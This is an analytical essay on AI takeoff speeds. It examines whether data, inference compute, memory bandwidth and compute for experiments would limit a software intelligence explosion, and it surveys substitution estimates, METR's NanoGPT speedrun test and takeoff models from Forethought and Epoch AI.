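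Forethought gives some reasons to expect that data problems would delay an intelligence explosion only modestly. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so AI can produce training data beyond its current ability. In many fields, data has already approached the level of the best experts, and this may not have slowed software progress. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than the result of a fitted model.

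The argument is most convincing for coding and mathematics, where programs can check much of the work. Choosing which research to pursue is harder to practise, because a project may take months to show whether it was worth doing. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay suggests that AI may need to learn from data about as efficiently as humans do before an explosion can begin, since researchers have to keep updating their judgement from a few examples as the field changes. If so, the need for data would delay the start of the takeoff more than it would slow the later stages.

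## What inference compute and memory add

The inference compute a company uses to run its AI researchers affects the quality of their work as well as the amount, so it matters for both the short-run and frozen-compute claims. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, but a company can change how it uses a finished model in much less time.

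A developer with more inference compute can have a model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The developer can also have the model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result, or run more copies of the model, each working on something different.

If every task takes ten times as much inference compute, a company with a fixed supply of chips can do only about a tenth as many tasks in the same time. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if better performance comes to depend on more inference, companies will be able to run fewer copies of each new model, and the first human-level systems may be very expensive to run. A takeoff could then begin with far fewer automated researchers than today's running costs would suggest.

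### The exchange rate between training and inference

Within limits, a model trained with less compute can match one trained with more if it uses more compute at inference. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much of one kind of compute can replace a given amount of the other, using results from language models, image classifiers and game-playing programs.

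| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute per task | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100× | about 10× |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Coding and formal proofs, where a program can check each attempt cheaply | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

The estimates exclude tasks that depend on specific facts or very particular skills. A model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out by thinking for longer. Combining methods also helps less than the separate figures suggest, because the methods often improve the answer in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most about 100- to 1,000-fold in most cases.

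Later evidence roughly agrees with the first row. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens of inference, while models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute may be smaller, because a smaller model does fewer calculations per token. If the models followed Chinchilla's proportions, the weaker ones had about a third of the parameters and used about 4.6 times as much inference compute.

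Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rule of thumb, that 10 times the inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. It relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning techniques were worth about ten times the pretraining compute includes the effects of both additional training and longer, more expensive thinking, so it isn't a pure exchange rate between inference and pretraining compute. It is hard to say which contributed more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* describes Toby Ord's reading of charts from OpenAI, in which 100 times more inference raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI is reluctant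 to conclude much from a few points on charts whose axes have no numbers.

By the ECI slope used earlier, a gain equal to that from 3 to 10 times the training compute is about 7 to 15 points, or roughly six months to a year of recent progress. A company could get this gain on some tasks without training a new model, which is another reason not to treat scale as fixed during a short takeoff. But it can't keep doing this on a fixed stock of chips, because after two tenfold increases in thinking time it could do only 1% as many tasks.

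New chips can be used for either training or inference, which makes them more valuable. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the example of a company that uses 10^26 FLOP for training and the same amount for inference. Doubling either its training compute or the number of copies it runs doubles output, so doubling both would quadruple it. This favours the compute-first view over several years, though the trade-off between training and inference compute usually holds only across a few orders of magnitude.

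### Why memory limits the number of copies

Training a model takes about three times as much calculation per token as running it, so the compute that trained a model could generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. In practice it often generates fewer than that, because the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why by separating inference into two stages. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, and its speed is usually limited by how fast the chips can calculate. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, a working record of the text so far.

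Many copies can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own working record. The time per token is therefore roughly:

time per token ≈ (size of parameters + number of copies × size of one working record) / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read per second. The parameters and all the working records also have to fit in memory at once.

### A worked example

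Kimi K2.6, an open model, has 1 trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes (GB) when each is stored in 4 bits (half a byte). By Epoch AI's figures, the working record for 8,000 tokens takes about 280 megabytes, so an agent (a copy of the model working through a long task) with 128,000 tokens in its record would need about 4.5 GB for that record.

Nvidia's GB300 rack contains 72 chips with 20.7 terabytes (TB) of fast memory between them. After loading the parameters, it has room for about 4,500 such agents.

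Reading speed limits the rack to far fewer agents. Its stated bandwidth is 576 TB a second. Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark runs of a closely related version of Kimi and found that chips achieved about 30% of their stated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. For each agent to write 35 tokens a second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds per token, which leaves 23.6 for reading after the delay. In that time it can read 4.07 TB. The parameters take 0.5 TB, and the remaining 3.57 TB is enough for about 800 agents.

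The table shows how larger models would reduce that number. A cluster of 1,000 racks has 72,000 chips.

| Model | Parameters | Working record per agent | Agents per rack | Agents on 1,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 0.5 TB | 4.5 GB | 800 | 800,000 |
| 2.8 trillion, same working record | 1.4 TB | 4.5 GB | 600 | 600,000 |
| 2.8 trillion, working record twice as large | 1.4 TB | 9 GB | 300 | 300,000 |
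| 5 trillion, working record twice as large | 2.5 TB | 9 GB | 180 | 180,000 |

With long contexts, the number of agents that can run depends more on the size of their working records than on the number of parameters. Making the model 2.8 times as large cuts the number of agents by only a quarter if the records stay the same size, but by nearly two-thirds if the records double in size.

These figures assume that each agent's earlier text is already in its working record. Epoch AI's own estimate for requests of this length works out to only about 300 users per rack, because the chips must process all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 they write. Real agents mostly reread old text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from stored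 prompts.

Memory may also explain why newer hardware helps large models so much. NVIDIA claims that, at best, GB300 racks do 15 times as much work per watt as H200 servers when running DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and 80 times as much when running Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 TB. An eight-chip H200 server has only about 1.1 TB of fast memory, so the model has to be split between servers.

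### The supply of memory

Memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) therefore base their estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the processor. They estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. It could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per agent. That is roughly 10 to 60 times as many. Delays in building data centres could postpone when either number is reached.

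Memory of all kinds is already scarce. Micron, one of the main manufacturers, expects shortages of memory and storage chips to worsen in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Manufacturers are prioritising HBM for AI data centres, so the shortage may affect other customers more. But AI companies need ordinary memory too. According to SemiAnalysis, long agent sessions strain HBM capacity, so operators move some working records to slower memory or storage drives.

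A forecaster who counts only FLOP can miss much of the growth in capacity to run AI agents. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with those sold up to the same quarter of 2026. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak speed at 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity figure comes from an index that Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) to account for memory and for communication between chips.

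That growth rate may not last. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that, by Li's index, a GB300 can run 8 times as many agents as an H200, but a chip from the next generation, Vera Rubin, can run only about 2.2 times as many as a GB300. The index also measures potential output, and in a test with Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved about half of what it predicted.

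Even if the world's computing capacity were growing 4.6-fold a year, new chips would add only about 46% to it in a three-month takeoff. A company could get more by diverting chips that serve its customers, but that is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing about 3.4-fold for a fixed model and context length.

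### How software adds copies without new chips

Software can greatly increase the number of agents that the same hardware can run. One method is quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, and another is compressing the working record. Kimi K2.6 compresses the record in a way that roughly quadruples the calculations needed for attention, the step in which the model compares tokens, but leaves far less data to read. The extra calculations are worthwhile because the chips would otherwise sit idle while data arrived from memory.

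Speculative decoding uses the same idle time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed when memory bandwidth is the limit. The table applies these methods to the 1-trillion-parameter model on a GB300 rack, ignoring any loss of quality.

| Software | Agents per rack |
|---|---|
| Parameters and working records both at 16 bits | 230 |
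| Parameters at 4 bits, working records at 8 bits (the example above) | 800 |
| The same, with working records half as large | 1,600 |
| The example above, with speculative decoding | 3,000 |
| Smaller working records and speculative decoding | 6,000 |

Software multiplies the number of agents by 26 from the first row of the table to the last. Developers already use most of these methods, though, so the table illustrates past gains better than it predicts future ones.

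Sparse models, such as the mixture-of-experts designs described earlier, need fewer calculations per token. The full set of parameters still has to be in memory, and when hundreds of agents share a rack, their tokens collectively use nearly all of those parameters. Sparsity therefore helps less with a shortage of memory than with a shortage of computing power.

Hardware and software improvements often arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. On a benchmark that counts simultaneous coding agents, GB300 racks supported 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, about 20 times as many as H200 chips, according to Forkast. NVIDIA attributes the gain to the combination of its chips and software.

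Prices reflect the combined effect over time. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question, using a model that gets at least 81.25% of them right, falls about 13-fold a year. This is the rate at which matching an existing level of performance gets cheaper, and cheaper hardware contributes to it, so the cost of running a company's best model may fall more slowly.

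### A second feedback loop

These gains matter for the frozen-compute claim because they let the research workforce grow while the number of chips stays the same. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing software progress into two sectors. Training efficiency determines how capable a model the company gets from its training compute. Inference efficiency determines how much work the finished model does with the chips that run it:

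effective inference compute = inference efficiency × inference compute

More capable AI speeds up research in both sectors. The resulting gains in inference efficiency let the same chips supply more research labour, which speeds up research in both sectors again and leads to still better models. This loop operates alongside the more familiar one, in which a better model directly improves training methods.

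Each loop's strength depends on the product of its steps' elasticities and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress on fixed compute accelerates by itself if the two loops' strengths add up to more than 1. Suppose the loop through better training methods has a strength of 0.8 and the loop through more efficient inference 0.3. Neither would be enough alone, but together they reach 1.1. Forecasters who consider only better training methods could therefore wrongly conclude that a software intelligence explosion won't happen.

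Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is weak for now, because spending more on research by current agents brings quickly diminishing returns. If extra research labour stopped helping altogether, the loop would disappear, however cheap each copy of an agent became.

### Whether many copies can replace a better model

Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, though the example relies on intuition rather than measurement. The same reasoning applies to copies of a weak AI.

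In Tadepalli's own model, research requires many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. More efficient inference increases the number of automated researchers, but they can't take over the remaining tasks. The model assumes that one task is a poor substitute for another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies would raise research output only about 6-fold. If it could do 90%, the limit would be about 370-fold. Beyond some point, then, the company needs a more capable model. Additional copies may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling research output less than doubles the speed of progress.

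The evidence on repeated attempts partly supports the objection. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That means 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success if p is 1%, but only a 0.03% chance if p is one in a million. In the second case, a better model that raised p would help far more than another 300 attempts. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less useful than independent ones.

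When a model makes many attempts at a problem, someone also has to recognise the successful one. Villalobos and Atkinson found that a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute when attempts were easy to check. When they were hard to check, inference compute could usefully increase only about 28-fold, which replaced just a tenfold increase in training compute.

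In AI research, a program can quickly test whether faster code gives the same results as the old code, so large numbers of agents should be good at finding such improvements. Checking whether a new training method works at scale takes much more compute, because the agents have to train models with it, which requires chips beyond those running the agents.

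## Whether research can speed up without more compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to run experiments on new training methods, so better algorithms depend on compute even before a company uses them in a large model. If extra thinking can't replace those experiments, then research can't speed up with a fixed amount of compute, no matter how many AI researchers a company can run.

### How companies divide their research compute

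Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It based the total, about $5 billion, on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, but had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of the total. The 10% figure is therefore rough, though final runs would still be a minority of research compute.

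In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. MiniMax's share might be higher because it could copy methods from the leaders and so needed fewer experiments, but Z.ai was also behind the leaders and its share is close to OpenAI's.

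The rest of the money pays for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data and for training models that the companies never release. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

Companies clearly think experiments are worth a lot of money. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity. For example, if compute for experiments accounts for two-thirds of the spending, 1% more of it produces about 0.67% more research. But this holds only near the company's current mix of people and chips, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed.

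### The substitution formula and its ceiling

Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, and L is human and AI research labour combined. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight α reflects how much compute matters at the start, and ρ reflects how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ).

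Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = ½), this ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), and Y has no ceiling.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 2× the labour | 100× the labour | 1,000,000× the labour | Unlimited labour |
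|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Tom Davidson also uses equal weights in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, so his ceilings match these. Other weights give very different ceilings. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 243 if compute has a weight of one-third, but 7.6 if its weight is two-thirds.

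Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies that research could speed up by a factor of at most about 2 to 100 without more compute. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall.

How restrictive a ceiling is depends on how much of current progress comes from compute. At the illustrative rates in the first section (4.5-fold a year for training compute and 3-fold for software), software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to maintain today's overall pace if compute stopped growing. Under that freeze, a ceiling of 2 would make AI progress slower than it is now, even with unlimited automated researchers. A ceiling of 5.7 would allow about 2.4 times today's overall pace, and a ceiling of 32 about 13.5 times. These are maximum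 speeds, and progress would slow again as new ideas became harder to find.

### Why the ceiling might be high

Davidson thinks the estimates from other industries are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Most also measure how output changes within a year or so. Longer-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

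The estimates also cover only additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

Davidson also argues that research requires experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic could reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as fast as the available compute. Davidson answers that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even as near-frontier experiments have become rarer.

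He also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Unlimited superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the training process, so he doubts that they would speed up progress by less than tenfold. They would also need to find only one approach that avoids the compute bottleneck. This argument is weaker than the others because, as he partly acknowledges, it relies on his intuitions about how fast progress could be, which is the point in dispute.

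Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. At those values, a shortage of compute would matter little at first but a great deal later in an explosion, as the table shows. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. At the normal rate of 3-fold a year, that much software progress would take about ten years.

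One critic, commenting on Davidson's post, thought he had given the formula too much credit. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs mattered equally in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, 1% more compute would now speed up progress by at most about 0.02%. Companies would be unlikely to spend billions on compute for so small a gain. Davidson found this a compelling reason to reject strongly negative values of ρ, at least in the simple formula.

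He pointed out, however, that the objection is much weaker if the important input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown by orders of magnitude. If a company's training runs become 100 times as expensive, it has to spend 100 times as much to keep running the same number of experiments at 0.1% of the size of those runs. This would explain why companies keep buying chips even if labour can't replace experiments. It also weakens Davidson's historical argument, because the number of near-frontier experiments at each leading company may not have fallen.

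Time could be a separate constraint. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, adding researchers or chips won't help much beyond some point.

Another commenter noted that companies would have bought more compute per researcher anyway, because chips had become much cheaper relative to wages. To estimate how well one input can replace the other, we need to compare the mix companies chose with the prices they paid.

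### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, research compute and the rental price of computation. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips, which gives this equation:

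ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If σ is large, companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use about 380 times as much research compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

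The two versions give different results because the prices they use moved in opposite directions relative to wages. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply, so companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because models grew so quickly, so companies seem to have kept paying for something they couldn't replace.

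The data can't show which version is right, mainly because hardly anyone outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, one unit of research compute for every three of training compute, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments in their data constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which is partly why that version explains 98% of the variation.

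The exact ratio matters less than whether it stayed constant. If research had always used nine times as much compute as final training, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimate, both values of σ would be unchanged. If the ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and much of the variation reflects growth in training compute over time.

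### How much compute past innovations needed

Which of the two versions is right depends on how large useful experiments have to be. Small tests can mislead researchers about methods whose gains appear only at scale, but published papers suggest that many innovations began with small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the paper introducing each one used.

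About half of the 36 algorithmic advances needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no total compute because they only made the same calculation more efficient, and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's training across many chips, used hardware about 50 times as fast as an H100.

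Barnett concludes that a cap on compute wouldn't dramatically slow algorithmic progress by itself. That supports Davidson, but Barnett's count covers only published successes. It leaves out failed ideas, much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, post-training, and the private methods of the leading companies. It also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably have found ways to test some of these ideas with less compute.

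The compute used per innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI could complete about 44 such projects a day with the chips it had at the end of 2025, if they ran at 30% of their peak speed. Successful experiments of this kind would therefore use only a small part of a leading company's compute.

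The trend could become a serious obstacle if AI researchers tried to make ten years of progress in one. Ten years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply the compute per innovation by about 11,000, and a single innovation would then occupy all of those chips for about eight months. This assumes that later ideas need more compute to test. If researchers used more compute mainly because they had more, the requirement would rise much less.

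### Agents with plenty of compute

In July 2026, METR published a test of what AI agents can achieve when compute is plentiful. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

METR measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. It estimated, partly from interviews with two leading contestants, that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and let them work for up to five days with 32 H100s.

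GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, the budgets beyond which people would have achieved more for the same money. The newer agents were still improving at those budgets. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is only $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon is $14,400.

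More compute would probably not have helped these agents much. Experiments already accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup encouraged waste. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One of the two human contestants said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. Together the two had earned 25 records, and each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips.

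In this contest, better judgement would have helped more than extra chips. But each training run costs less than a dollar, so ideas are unusually cheap to test. By Epoch AI's assumptions, an experiment at 1% of GPT-4.5's scale would have cost about $1 million to $12 million. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test several newer models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

Companies may already be shifting compute from experiments to AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently found its coding agents worth a much larger share of its compute. But the starting share can't have been above 1%, because a 100-fold increase from 1% would take up all of its research compute, and it may have been much lower. The statement also doesn't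 show whether the agents reduced the need for experiments or only wrote the code for them faster.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that the debate relies on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly varied amounts of labour and compute, then compare how much each team reduces the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Random assignment matters because managers normally give more chips to the projects they expect to succeed, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

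A trial would have to give teams very different ratios of labour to compute. Doubling the labour speeds up progress by 33–41% across the values of ρ in the table, and real teams vary too much for a company to tell those predictions apart. With 100 times the labour, the predicted speedup ranges from twofold to tenfold. No company could hire that many extra researchers for a trial, but it could cut some teams' compute to a hundredth. By the same formula, their pace would fall to 10% of normal if ρ is 0, to 4% if ρ is −0.4 and to 2% if ρ is −1.

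Even so, the trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, which would also make it easier to vary the amount of labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their answers would help to estimate the weight α but would be little help in estimating the ceiling, because doubling gives similar results for every value of ρ.

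A short trial could also exaggerate the bottleneck, because teams accustomed to plentiful compute would need time to learn to work with less. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the company would have to vary the size of the model that each improvement must work on. If teams with the same staff and chips made much less progress on large models than on small ones, the number of near-frontier experiments would be the better measure of what research needs.

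## What takeoff models give when compute and algorithms are both included

No company has published an experiment that shows how far research labour can replace compute, so forecasters combine the estimates they have in formal models of a takeoff. Nearly all these models include a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. Nearly all also assume that each improvement is harder to find than the last. The models differ mainly in what else they allow to grow.

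### Crossing a gap in effective compute

Much of this work builds on Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. In the report's model, to automate a given share of cognitive tasks, developers need enough training compute to produce AI that can do those tasks and enough inference compute to run enough copies to replace the people doing them.

In a compute-centric model, a takeoff lasts as long as developers take to raise effective compute from the level that automates 20% of tasks to the level that automates all of them. The table gives this duration for three possible gaps between those levels. It starts from the illustrative rates in the first section, 4.5-fold a year for training compute and 3-fold for software, and then triples the pace of software progress to represent a hypothetical speedup from AI.

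| Extra effective compute needed | Starting pace | Software progress tripled | Tripled, with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 1.8 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000× | 3.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 1,000,000× | 5.3 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |

Freezing compute makes the accelerated takeoff about 46% longer if software progress doesn't slow down too. The size of the gap matters more, since a million-fold gap takes three times as long to cross as a 100-fold one.

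Davidson also expected the doubling time of world output to shrink by a factor of 3 or 4 a couple of times in a row, for example from 24 years to 8 and then to 2. He put the chance of it shrinking by a factor of more than 8 in a single step at over 20%. Physical equipment limits growth in this model. If equipment and technology stayed the same, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold.

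### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) holds compute fixed from the moment AI can do all the work of AI research. In its opening toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third then takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and each later doubling is faster still. This pattern would reach infinite efficiency after eight months if physical limits didn't stop it first.

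The difference depends on a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because each AI needs half as much computing power to run or because it has become correspondingly more capable. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took one month. At the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025, ten doublings would take five years.

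| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

The exact value of r makes little difference to the early part of a takeoff if r is above 1, but a very large difference if it is below 1. A takeoff that later slows down can still start fast. With r at 0.7, for example, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

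Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Epoch AI's central estimates include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Tadepalli lists a later estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Eth and Davidson settle on 1 to 4, because most such figures leave out post-training and entirely new capabilities. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not have the growing supply of compute that past researchers had.

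That last adjustment is a judgement, and it determines whether their range includes values below 1. As a rough calculation, suppose software efficiency triples each year while a company's staff grows 2.4-fold and its compute for experiments grows 4-fold. If staff and compute matter equally, research effort grows about 3.1-fold a year, which makes r about 0.97.

Now suppose compute stops growing. If AI labour is the only input that still increases, just half of the research effort responds to better software, so the effective value of r falls to 0.49 and ten doublings would take about a century. But if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments at the same rate, as Davidson argues, r stays at 0.97 and ten doublings take about 11 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether useful experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. The two versions of Whitfill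 and Wu's estimate differ on this question.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives a roughly 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year. Progress that fast doesn't require r to stay above 1 for long, since much of the speed can come from the initial surge in research labour.

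Training time would also slow the loop, because researchers can't immediately use what they have discovered if each new system takes months to train. Eth and Davidson argue that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful system. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one.

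### Adding chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, adds two hardware feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. The two columns of probabilities exclude the effects of obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it | Room for growth in effective compute |
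|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to change factories and print chips | 65% | 75% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The hardware loops are slower but more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of research on computer hardware has doubled the computation available per dollar about five times, compared with perhaps one doubling for software. Production can keep growing at the same rate without new discoveries, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials last.

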